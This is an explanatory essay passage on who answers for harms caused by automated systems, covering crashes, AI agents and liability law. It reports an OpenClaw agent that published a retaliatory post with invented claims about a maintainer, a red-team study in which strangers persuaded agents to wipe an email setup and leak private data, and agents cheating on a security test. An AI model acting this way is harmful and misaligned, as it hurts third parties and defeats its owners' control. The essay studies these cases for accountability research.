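Her best example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. But Airbus already knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them on other planes. The stall warning also stopped when the nose was dangerously high and came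 back when a pilot lowered it, so the right action set off the alarm. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours supervising automated aircraft and had little practice recovering from a stall.

Elish does not say that the pilots made no mistakes, or that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses unless patients complained of pain, and by the time the story became public, investigators had spent months looking for the cause. Elish infers that operators are more likely to take the blame when an accident attracts immediate publicity and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

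Within days of the crash, the police released video of Vasquez looking down and then gasping, and their chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. The footage from the front of the car made the road look much darker than it was, so Herzberg seemed to appear suddenly, which at first helped Vasquez too. Opinion turned against Vasquez after the police obtained the streaming records. Elish, writing before the indictment, already thought self-driving cars would "probably" create moral crumple zones.

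Vasquez fits the description only in part. She could brake, which gave her a good deal of control, and she broke a rule she could have followed. But she did not write the software that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, disable Volvo's automatic emergency braking, remove the second operator or decide that nobody would watch the videos. She could stop one car, but an accountable person needs the authority to set limits on the whole system and to refuse to deploy it. Convicting her for her own neglect was defensible, but it was unfair that no criminal court examined anyone else's conduct.

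Her guilt did not make her the only person responsible for Herzberg's death. Uber's managers could have answered for the decision to put one person in each car, but the NTSB's findings refer to the company and do not single out any executive. If Uber had made one executive accountable for the safety of its tests, as TSB did with Abarca for its move, and had given that person the power to ground the cars, Miller would have had an obvious person to email. A prosecutor would also have had to consider what that executive did after reading the email.

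### Whom people blame when control is shared

Experiments suggest that the public's reaction to Vasquez was not unusual. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people to divide the blame for imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

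In some stories, the main driver was steering safely until the second driver intervened and caused the crash. Only the second driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. Both had made mistakes, and participants blamed the machine less than the human. The Tempe crash was of this second kind, because the software was the main driver and Vasquez failed to intervene.

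Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automated cars, and that legislation might regulate such cars better. Their participants read short invented stories, whereas a jury would hear weeks of evidence about disabled brakes and unwatched videos. The finding doesn't prove that participants were wrong to blame the human more, since people can understand a duty and choose to neglect it. But it gives a company reason to expect that a human in the driver's seat will draw blame away from its product, and so a reason to put someone there even if she adds little to safety.

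### The British alternative

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. She must still insure it and take over if it gives her proper warning. If such a car ran someone over because its software had misclassified them, the authorities would investigate the company first.

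The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because it counts a car as driving itself only if nobody has to watch it and be ready to intervene at once. Uber's test car needed someone to do that. But the same definition prevents a company from selling a car as self-driving while relying on its owner to catch the software's mistakes, so a car sold that way has to be safe without the owner watching it. Test drivers still count as driving and are responsible for watching the road, so their employers still have to give them a job that people can do.

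The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or to withhold information they need, and it provides for a nominated individual to answer for that information. This person has to find out what the company knows about its car's faults and make sure the regulator is told about them. That duty is narrower than answering for everything the car does, and much easier to perform than Vasquez's, because it does not require predicting a crash or staying alert through thousands of uneventful miles. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it planned to allow pilots of self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

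## The AI agent that attacked a software maintainer and had no known owner

Vasquez was at the wheel when Uber's car hit Herzberg, so the police knew at once whom to question. In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer's reputation. The harm was far less serious than Herzberg's death, but the maintainer had no way to find out who had deployed the agent, so no one could be held accountable.

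### The rejected code and the attack

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a code library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. He and the other maintainers decide which changes from the public to accept. They had received a surge of poor contributions from AI tools, so matplotlib required a human who understood the code to take part in each new contribution.

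On GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. The maintainers had set the task aside for beginners with the label "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to do it himself. He closed the request because the account belonged to an AI agent that went by MJ Rathbun.

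The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information and published a post of about 1,100 words about him on its own blog. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the post to 11 February. The post accused him of prejudice, said he was protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as facts. The agent linked to it under the closed request. It later published an apology, but the original post stayed online and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects.

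The agent ran on OpenClaw, free open-source software that connects a language model to tools such as email and a command line and lets the model work for days with little supervision. The agent can rewrite SOUL.md, the text file that describes its personality. People run OpenClaw on their own computers, so no company can shut down every copy. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that whoever deployed an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer it runs on.

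The attack persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog.

### What the operator said

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In an explanation that Shambaugh published, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in science-related projects, propose the fixes, and blog often so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, and said that the only guidance after the criticism began was "you should act more professional".

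SOUL.md described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to retaliate and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down was added, so the agent may have written it.

Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% likely that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% likely that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. His best evidence that the agent acted without direction is that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, too fast for a person to have done the research by hand. But he had no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub, and the operator may have made up the whole explanation.

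How much the operator is to blame depends heavily on which of these is true. An operator who ordered the attack acted maliciously, and one who never read the blog was careless, but either one owed Shambaugh an answer.

The operator could have foreseen the risk of a damaging post, even though Shambaugh knew of no earlier case in which an agent outside a laboratory had tried to bully someone like this. People who publish things have always risked saying something false and damaging about a real person, and the operator had given a language model a blog that nobody checked. Holding each post as a draft until the operator had read it would have dealt with that risk, and the operator didn't need to predict a quarrel over chart software to think of doing so. The operator did run the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, so that it could not leak the operator's personal data,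 but there was no comparable protection for anyone else.

### What a designated person would have changed

If Shambaugh had known whom to contact, he could have complained on the first day. Instead, he published an appeal asking everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. To rule out impostors, he asked the owner to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

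Someone could also have stopped the agent, which was still running six days after it published the attack. Its account soon went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, so a comment from the account was wrong to argue that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. But being able to reach the operator would not have been enough, because the operator already knew about the complaints and left the agent running. In Shambaugh's view, this was because the experiment had become too interesting to end. A person who had accepted a duty to deal with complaints would have had less excuse for leaving it running.

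Finally, the agent had no known owner who could correct the record, whereas the technology site Ars Technica could correct an error it made the same week. Its article on the incident contained quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted this and retracted the article, and the reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to blame and left more than 1,300 comments. The retraction notice led some people to think that the whole story was false, but Shambaugh was able to raise this with an editor.

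Ars Technica could retract the invented quotations without having foreseen them. A person can also read a complaint, switch off an agent or take down a post without having predicted what the agent would do. The objection to naming one person, that she can't predict the agent's actions, therefore doesn't apply to these three tasks.

### Twenty questions about unaccountability

Nguyen and colleagues used the incident to try out a test for systems that nobody answers for. They searched a database of academic papers for work on AI and unaccountability, screened the 472 results, followed up citations, and selected 15 papers. They then returned to 27 interviews with engineers, lawyers and researchers that they had recorded for a broader project. From these papers and interviews, they drew 20 conditions that undermine accountability. Two came only from the interviews, and one of those is that many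 practitioners have never come across the standards that apply to their work.

Nguyen and colleagues turned each condition into a question, such as whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable when the AI does harm, or whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. They answered the questions for OpenClaw from its documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis. They found 17 of the 20 conditions. The three they did not detect were people deferring to the AI's judgment, people claiming that it was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

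The score is less damning than it sounds, because some of the questions have the same answer for every AI agent. The retailer's refund agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, it cannot experience consequences, and nobody can fully explain its outputs. The retailer would show at least four of the conditions even if its head of refunds answered every complaint within the hour. Some answers also describe OpenClaw in general rather than the agent that attacked Shambaugh. Nguyen and colleagues answer the question about authority by saying that OpenClaw has no central kill switch. Its developers do lack one, but this agent's operator could stop it and eventually did. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that they tried the test on only one system, which was unusually autonomous.

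Their larger claim is that under some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, no amount of effort can make anyone accountable until the arrangement changes. They rank the conditions by how hard they are to fix. The easiest is a company's failure to say who is responsible, which it can fix by saying so. Others require new laws or different incentives, and whoever benefits from the present ones will resist. The hardest is the AI's inability to feel punishment or remorse. In that case, the law can only put the burden on a human or restrict the system's use.

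Much of this is true by definition, since Nguyen and colleagues define these arrangements as ones in which nobody suitable is available to answer. The OpenClaw case also raises a problem for the claim. The gap began to close when one person posted a message, though the software, its licence and the companies behind the models didn't change. Either the message counts as a new arrangement, in which case changing an arrangement can be very easy, or some accountability was possible under the old one.

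Shambaugh published appeals and, with a reader's help, reconstructed the agent's working hours from GitHub's records, but he still didn't know whose agent it was. Only the operator could tell him, and nothing obliged the operator to do so. This is a good reason to make someone accountable for an agent before it starts work, because the people it harms may be unable to find anyone afterwards.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

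Knowing who owns an agent does not settle every question about accountability either. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, each with a known owner who could change its permissions. The agents had email accounts, access to a group chat and free use of the command line on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The experiment was meant to find which failures could happen, so it gives no failure rates.

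In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash emailed it a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret and then told it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. She kept pressing until it offered to reset its whole email set-up, which she approved twice. Ash wiped the set-up on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. He had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

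Other strangers got private information. One invented an urgent deadline and obtained a list of 124 emails from Ash, then the full text of nine that were unrelated to him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for its owner's social security number but disclosed the number when asked for the contents of the email containing it. The agents turned down some requests. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, though it gave away his private email address in the process.

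Shapira and colleagues list five parties who could be at fault for Ash's lost email: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw and the company that trained the model. They do not choose one, and they conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs".

The first half of that conclusion is too pessimistic. The researcher can explain why she approved the reset, the owner can explain why a stranger's approval was enough, and OpenClaw's developers can explain why their software did not check whose approval it was. Several people are often accountable for the same incident, and a designated owner would at least be the obvious person to ask first.

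The experiment is more troubling for the owner's authority. A person who can set limits on an agent has less control than she thinks if any stranger can persuade it to ignore them. Shapira and colleagues attribute the problem to how language models work. The model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, with no reliable way to distinguish which words carry authority. The important limits therefore have to be enforced outside the model. If the retailer's payment system blocks any refund above a set sum, a customer who persuades the agent to attempt a larger one still won't receive it. Ash's owner chose to run it without such limits, which was the point of the experiment, but a manager who did the same with real customers would find that hard to justify.

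### What it takes to link an agent to a person

Four things would connect an agent's actions to someone accountable for them. The first is an identifier that other people can check. A display name isn't enough, because anyone can open an account under the name MJ Rathbun. Shapira and colleagues describe earlier proposals for a unique identifier that can be traced to a human, and for shared protocols that link actions to identities, much as existing protocols let a browser check that it has reached the right website.

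An identifier shows whose agent acted, but not whether the owner had allowed the action. Checking that requires a record of delegated permission, which states who authorised the agent, for which tasks, within what limits and until when. For the refund agent, the record might show that the head of refunds had allowed it to pay small refunds and to email only customers. If it then wrote to a supplier, an investigator could see that it had gone beyond its permission and ask why nothing had blocked it.

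Logs record what an agent did and on whose instructions. Without them, Shambaugh could only estimate how likely it was that the operator had ordered the attack. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no company held the full history, and Shambaugh had to take the operator's word for what SOUL.md had contained. Logs are much more useful as evidence if the owner cannot edit them.

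The last requirement is a way to stop the agent. The owner can shut it down or cancel the passwords and digital keys it uses, and a platform can close its account. Stopping an agent should not erase the public record of what it did, which is why Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account. These requirements are easier to meet inside a company, which issues the accounts and can keep its own list of owners.

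### NIST's work on agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, began work on these questions shortly before the attack. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper called *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which consists largely of questions. It asks what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. When NIST (2026) announced the paper on 5 February, it also asked about auditing and "non-repudiation", or evidence that stops people from later denying what they did.

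More than 600 formal responses arrived, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a NIST talk on 10 November. The listing also mentions a planned project to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents and control what they may do. Meanwhile, NIST staff had started a series of blog posts. Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future* in August, and Booth (2026) followed with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October.

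In mid-November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarised the responses and invited more comments, but the centre had not yet drafted a project description. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The centre is considering guidelines for organisations, which could help the retailer but would not reach a hobbyist who runs an agent at home and has no security department to apply them.

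### The privacy objection

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable, make their owners traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce this. The obvious objection is that tying every agent to a named human would expose many innocent people, such as someone using an agent to research an illness or to help publish criticism of a government that jails its critics. A public register of owners would also help anyone planning a similar attack, since the agent built its case against Shambaugh from information it found under his real name.

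Shambaugh told the operator they could write anonymously, and he kept the clues he found about their location to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. He still got an explanation and had the agent shut down. So an owner can do much of what accountability requires without being publicly named.

An anonymous owner, however, can escape accountability. Shambaugh thought the operator had done so by withholding a name, and under Bovens's definition he was largely right. The operator gave an account, but nobody could insist on further answers or impose any consequence beyond angry comments. A reasonable compromise would be a sealed register, in which a platform or registrar holds the owner's name, passes on complaints and reveals the name only when a court orders it to. The register could leak, though, and it would do little to reassure the people with most to fear from their own courts.

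Registration would also do little about owners who mean harm, who could register under a false name or not at all. OpenClaw runs without any registration, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, required only an unverified account on X. Platforms could turn away unregistered agents, but they would need to tell agents from people, perhaps by making everyone prove that they are human. Even people who have never used an agent would lose some privacy.

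This is a reason to limit the rule to agents that publish, spend money or contact strangers. MJ Rathbun would have needed a registered owner before its first blog post, while an agent that only reads medical papers for the person who runs it would not need one.

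## Owners of dangerous animals and the law on AI agents

Even if Shambaugh had learned who ran the agent that attacked him, he could have got compensation only if the law made that person pay. Animals caused a similar problem long before software. A dog or a horse acts on its own and nobody can sue it, so courts made its keeper pay for the harm it caused, in some cases even when the keeper had done nothing wrong.

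### Tigers, horses and their keepers

Under English common law, the keeper of a wild animal such as a tiger was strictly liable for the harm it did, even if he had been careful. The keeper of a domestic animal was strictly liable only if he knew that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency, such as a habit of biting. Otherwise the victim had to prove that the keeper had been careless.

The Animals Act 1971 replaced these rules in England but kept the division between wild and domestic animals. As the House of Lords explained in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), a species is dangerous under the Act if people in the British Islands do not commonly domesticate it and its adults are likely to do severe damage. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for any damage it does, even if he took every precaution and did not know tigers were dangerous. He has only a few defences, for instance that the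 victim was trespassing or was entirely to blame.

The keeper of a horse, a dog or any other animal outside the dangerous species is strictly liable if three conditions hold:

- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or was likely to be severe if it happened.
- This likelihood came from characteristics that the species does not normally have, or has only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
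- The keeper knew of those characteristics.

### The horses that bolted

Shortly after midnight on 29 August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from the Devon hotel he managed when a horse ran across the road and hit his car, injuring him badly. The horse was one of three that Andrew and Susan Henley kept in a field about a mile away. Something had terrified the horses, and nobody found out what. They pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one, trampled through bracken, and fled along a track and a minor road to the dual carriageway.

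Mirvahedy first argued that the Henleys had not fenced the field properly. The trial judge rejected this, and Mirvahedy did not appeal on that point. The remaining dispute was whether careful keepers had to pay damages when a horse did what any horse might do if frightened badly enough.

The Act is ambiguous about this. Horses do not normally crash through fences, but they do when they panic. If panic counts as a "particular circumstance", the Henleys were liable. But the Act can also be read as covering only abnormal animals, in which case they were not liable, because it is normal for a terrified horse to run. The judges held the Henleys liable by three to two. Lord Nicholls, who called the wording "opaque", saw sensible policy arguments on both sides. People who choose to keep an animal they know can be dangerous should perhaps bear the risk, but ordinary animals are also part of country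 life, and perhaps everyone should put up with the risk. He thought that the choice was Parliament's, and that the judges' task was to work out what it had chosen.

The Henleys could not have predicted that their horses would bolt that night, but they knew that horses run when frightened. According to Thompsons' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act*, the Court of Appeal later confirmed that a keeper need not know that a particular horse has behaved this way before, as long as he knows that horses in general tend to. As in the case of the Edinburgh manhole, it is enough to foresee the kind of harm. Animal law puts a heavier burden on the person in charge, however, because the Henleys were liable even though they had not been careless, as the Post Office workers had.

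### An animal that merely does as it likes

Liability for domestic animals still has a limit, which the Court of Appeal set out in *Clark v Bowlt* (2006). Mrs Bowlt was riding her horse along a grass verge. Mr Clark slowed his car to 15 mph or less to pass her, and the horse moved into the road and hit it. The trial judge found that neither had been careless, but he awarded Mr Clark a little over £8,000. He reasoned that horses usually follow their riders' directions but can sometimes assert a will of their own, and that Mrs Bowlt knew this.

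The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Lord Phillips doubted that a horse occasionally moving "otherwise than as directed" was a characteristic at all, and the trial judge had not identified any particular circumstances in which it appeared. The horse's weight made a collision dangerous, but horses are always heavy. Lord Justice Sedley added that, if Clark were right, hardly any keeper of a domestic animal would escape liability.

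An AI agent usually follows its user's instructions and sometimes does something else, which closely matches the description that failed in *Clark v Bowlt*. If courts treated agents like horses, a victim would have to identify a more specific tendency than unpredictability, such as language models' tendency to obey instructions in a stranger's email. The deployer would then be liable if he knew that agents in general do this, even if his own agent had never done it.

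### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

In 2026, law lecturer Jordi Weinstock, law professor Jonathan Zittrain and AI scientist Josh Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center proposed sorting AI agents in a similar way. In the *Harvard Gazette* interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock explains that they measure an agent's dangerousness, meaning how much harm it can do, and its domesticity, meaning how far someone controls it and can answer for it. Dangerousness rises sharply if the agent has access to money.

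Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, traces the idea to medieval English law. Most dogs were working animals that people considered safe, and the law controlled the dangerous ones through their owners. People tolerated foxes, which belonged to nobody, and killed wolves. The four modern categories are:

| Category | Danger | Owner | Examples | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
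| Pomeranian | Low | Clear | A customer service or city advice chatbot | The company or public body that runs it |
| Pit bull | High | Clear | A self-driving car, or a system that ranks emergency patients | The manufacturer or the hospital, under closer regulation |
| Fox | Low | None | An open-source model that thousands of people have copied and altered | Usually nobody, unless the creator was malicious or extremely careless |
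| Wolf | High | None | An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | Perhaps nobody, under existing law |

Farrar's example of a Pomeranian is MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched to advise businesses. It told them they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall wrote those answers, but the city still had to correct them and compensate anyone they harmed.

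Weinstock finds that people struggle most with a true wolf, an agent with no owner, because the law has always assumed that somebody is responsible for an agent. He imagines thousands of layers of agents giving one another work, until nobody can trace a harm to the person who started the chain. He also worries about strays, agents that someone started for a task long ago and then forgot. He suggests that a bank's website could refuse any agent without something like a dog collar to identify its owner, and that a shop could let agents browse but not buy. He would also consider giving ownerless agents a legal status like a company's, so that people could sue them.

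The proposal is useful for deciding which agents need most attention, but its examples of ownerless agents are doubtful. One of Weinstock's foxes is plainly the agent that attacked Shambaugh, but that agent had an operator, so it was closer to a dog without a collar. Farrar compares wolves to the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test. Those agents surprised their creators, but they belonged to a very large company that was easy to find.

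Under the Animals Act, when an animal escapes or its owner abandons it, the last keeper remains its keeper in law until someone else takes it on. If the same rule applied to agents, a person who forgot about an agent would remain liable for it, and so would have a good reason to switch it off before losing interest. That would leave far fewer agents without a keeper. The rule would not help a victim who cannot find out who the last keeper was. For her, it matters more that agents carry identification linking them to their keepers.

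### What counts as a dangerous agent

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests adapting the Animals Act more directly. An agent's user would be its keeper, and the dangerous species would include agents that have known criminal tendencies, lack safeguards, or run on open-source models that nobody has tested properly. The paper acknowledges that if an agent has never misbehaved, its user will not know that it is dangerous and so will not be liable.

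The keeper of a tiger is liable whether or not he knows that it is dangerous. Similarly, if a law listed certain agents as dangerous, courts would not need to ask what their users knew. The keeper's knowledge does matter under the rule for horses, but a clean record is no defence if the animal's dangerous tendency is common knowledge. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) gives the example of an owner whose four-foot fence has always held his golden retriever and who then buys a Belgian Malinois, a much more energetic breed. He could not excuse himself by saying that the new dog had never jumped a fence before.

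The harder task is to decide which agents belong on the list. An agent's danger, unlike a tiger's, depends heavily on what its deployer has connected it to. The retailer's refund agent can do little harm if it can pay out only small sums. The same model is much more dangerous with access to the whole customer database and an open email account, and the head of refunds can make it safer again in a few minutes by withdrawing that access. The law would therefore do better to classify agents by the powers people give them than to list dangerous models.

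### Where the comparison fails

Because no company builds tigers, a tiger's keeper is the only person a court can sensibly pursue. An AI agent also has a developer, who chose its training data and safeguards. An analysis on Lawfare argues that these choices put the developer in the best position to prevent faults, and that the developer can spread the cost through its prices. If the law made only the keeper pay, as it does for animals, the party best able to make the agent safer would not be liable.

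In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares AI developers to owners of dangerous animals. If a neighbour's pet tiger bites off someone's hand, or rubble from nearby blasting hits them, they can claim compensation however careful the neighbour or the blasters were. American law calls such activities "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can create large risks even when people take care. Weil thinks developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category, and it is uncommon in the ordinary sense because few companies do it. His argument is harder to extend to deployers, because using an agent to answer customers is already too common to count as abnormal.

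One horse may kick while another is gentle, but a fault in an AI model is present in every copy. This makes it easier to show that a deployer should have known of the fault, because someone else's copy may already have revealed it. Having many copies can also make it much harder to establish what happened. *How to Count AIs* points out that a court first needs to know which AI did the harm. What looks like one agent may be a group of copies running on several models, and agents can copy themselves, merge and split.

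Unlike an animal, an AI agent may follow a stranger's written instructions, as Ash did when a researcher persuaded it to wipe its owner's email set-up. The Animals Act's short list of defences does not include interference by a stranger, so a keeper has to pay even if a passer-by frightened the horse with fireworks. It seems fair to treat deployers the same way, because the victim did not decide to let the agent read email from strangers, and the deployer can try to recover the money from the attacker.

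### The defence that the AI acted by itself

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights to Toronto after his grandmother died. The site's chatbot told him he could pay full price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. This was wrong. Another page on the site gave the correct policy, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".

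The tribunal in the Air Canada chatbot case held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This was liability for carelessness, not strict liability, so the case does not establish that companies must pay for whatever their AI does, though it is often cited as proof of that. The chatbot also only answered questions, so the case did not involve an agent that takes actions. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, though few judges are likely to find the airline's argument more convincing than the tribunal did.

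California has put a similar rule into a statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that harmed someone (quoted in Srinivasan 2026). If sued over the harm, they may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. They keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and about what they could have foreseen. The statute therefore prevents a retailer from blaming its agent but doesn't make the retailer liable. A customer who sues for negligence still has to prove it, and the retailer can still reply that no reasonable firm would have expected the failure. Srinivasan thinks the statute assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, an assumption that works less well when several agents from different companies act together. She would require systems that make the agents' actions traceable to be in place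 before harm occurs.

American courts may hold suppliers liable on other grounds. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. The court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it, so Workday could be liable along with them. PYMNTS also reports a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that a contract dividing risk between a supplier and its customer does not bind consumers or regulators.

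European Union law comes closest to the rule for tigers. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer has to pay even if it was not careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, so the manufacturer may be liable for harm caused by what the system learned. If the technology is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, the court can presume one.

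The directive still has gaps that matter for AI agents. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or breaches of privacy. A customer whose refund the retailer's agent wrongly refused could therefore claim nothing under it, nor could customers whose records the agent emailed to a kettle supplier. Manufacturers can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. Where it applies, the defence would protect manufacturers from liability for some failures that nobody had thought of.

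### The gap for model developers

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Suppose the refund agent leaks the customer records. The retailer chose to connect the agent to email, and the developer did not know that it would. If the customers sue the developer for negligence, the developer can argue that it could not have foreseen what this retailer would do with a general-purpose model. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that an agent may take a harmful course that its user did not fully choose and its developer did not specifically foresee.

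Yao proposes treating such cases differently depending on whether the user simply used the agent as a tool, the user and the agent planned something jointly, or the agent drifted from its task by itself. In the first case, the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings are enough. The refund agent's email to the supplier looks like drift. The retailer's weak limits helped make it possible, but the model also sent personal data to a stranger without being told to, so it is hard to see why only the retailer should pay.

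The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for such a law after a series of incidents with AI agents, some of which happened during testing, before the product was sold. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that go rogue. If the experts are right, the threat of lawsuits will give developers little reason to be careful.

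### Why criminal law is harder

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. The accused must have intended the crime or, for some offences, knowingly taken an unreasonable risk (recklessness). An AI agent can carry out the act, but no court will find that it had a guilty mind.

This causes no trouble when a person deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes an old English case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she innocently passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, although his wife had handed over the apple. A thief who tells an agent to empty bank accounts is in much the same position as Saunders.

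Suppose a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and comes back weeks later to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to register the company and run the meetings. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the people the agent hired are guilty only if they knew what they were joining. In the apple case, the wife was innocent, but the law could hold her husband responsible because he had planned the poisoning. Here, no person planned the scheme.

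*The AI Criminal Mastermind* judges four parties in each of five scenarios and finds no liability in nine of the 20 outcomes. This count overstates the gap in liability, because one of the four parties is always the AI agent, which accounts for five of the nine. Also, only one person has to be guilty for someone to answer for a crime. The pyramid scheme scenario still leaves a gap, unless the user had some warning. For example, if the agent had already proposed two frauds and the user had told it to carry on, a prosecutor could argue that the user was reckless.

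The paper proposes closing the gap partly with strict liability offences, like those that apply when a factory lets chemicals into a river. For users, these would cover risks that have become common knowledge. But as Kiener objected in the case of commanders, such offences suit minor regulatory breaches better than serious crimes. A more promising suggestion comes from Australia, where courts can infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. A developer that releases an agent without serious testing could then count as reckless, even if no single employee knew enough to be guilty. This would make it easier to convict the company, but it wouldn't identify who inside it should have ordered the tests.

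### Who pays and who explains

Strict liability settles who must pay for a harm but does little to make anyone explain it. Mirvahedy's successful claim did not require the Henleys to justify anything. The court examined their decisions only when it considered his claim that they had been careless with the fence, which he lost. In *Clark v Bowlt*, the legal department of a livestock insurance company instructed Mrs Bowlt's barrister, so a company with no part in the accident had a strong interest in who paid. Insurance is a sensible way to provide compensation, as is California's fund for escaped burns, but an insurer cannot explain why a rider chose a busy road.

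Companies can also pay damages without explaining who was responsible for a chatbot. The tribunal in Moffatt's case noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The airline lost, but nobody had to say who had approved the chatbot or checked its answers.

Making the agent itself a legal person, as Weinstock suggests for wolves, would not supply an explanation either. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who shows that the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, among them companies, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An agent with a bank account could pay a fine, but without such an officeholder, a court could not make anyone appear and give the agent's reasons.

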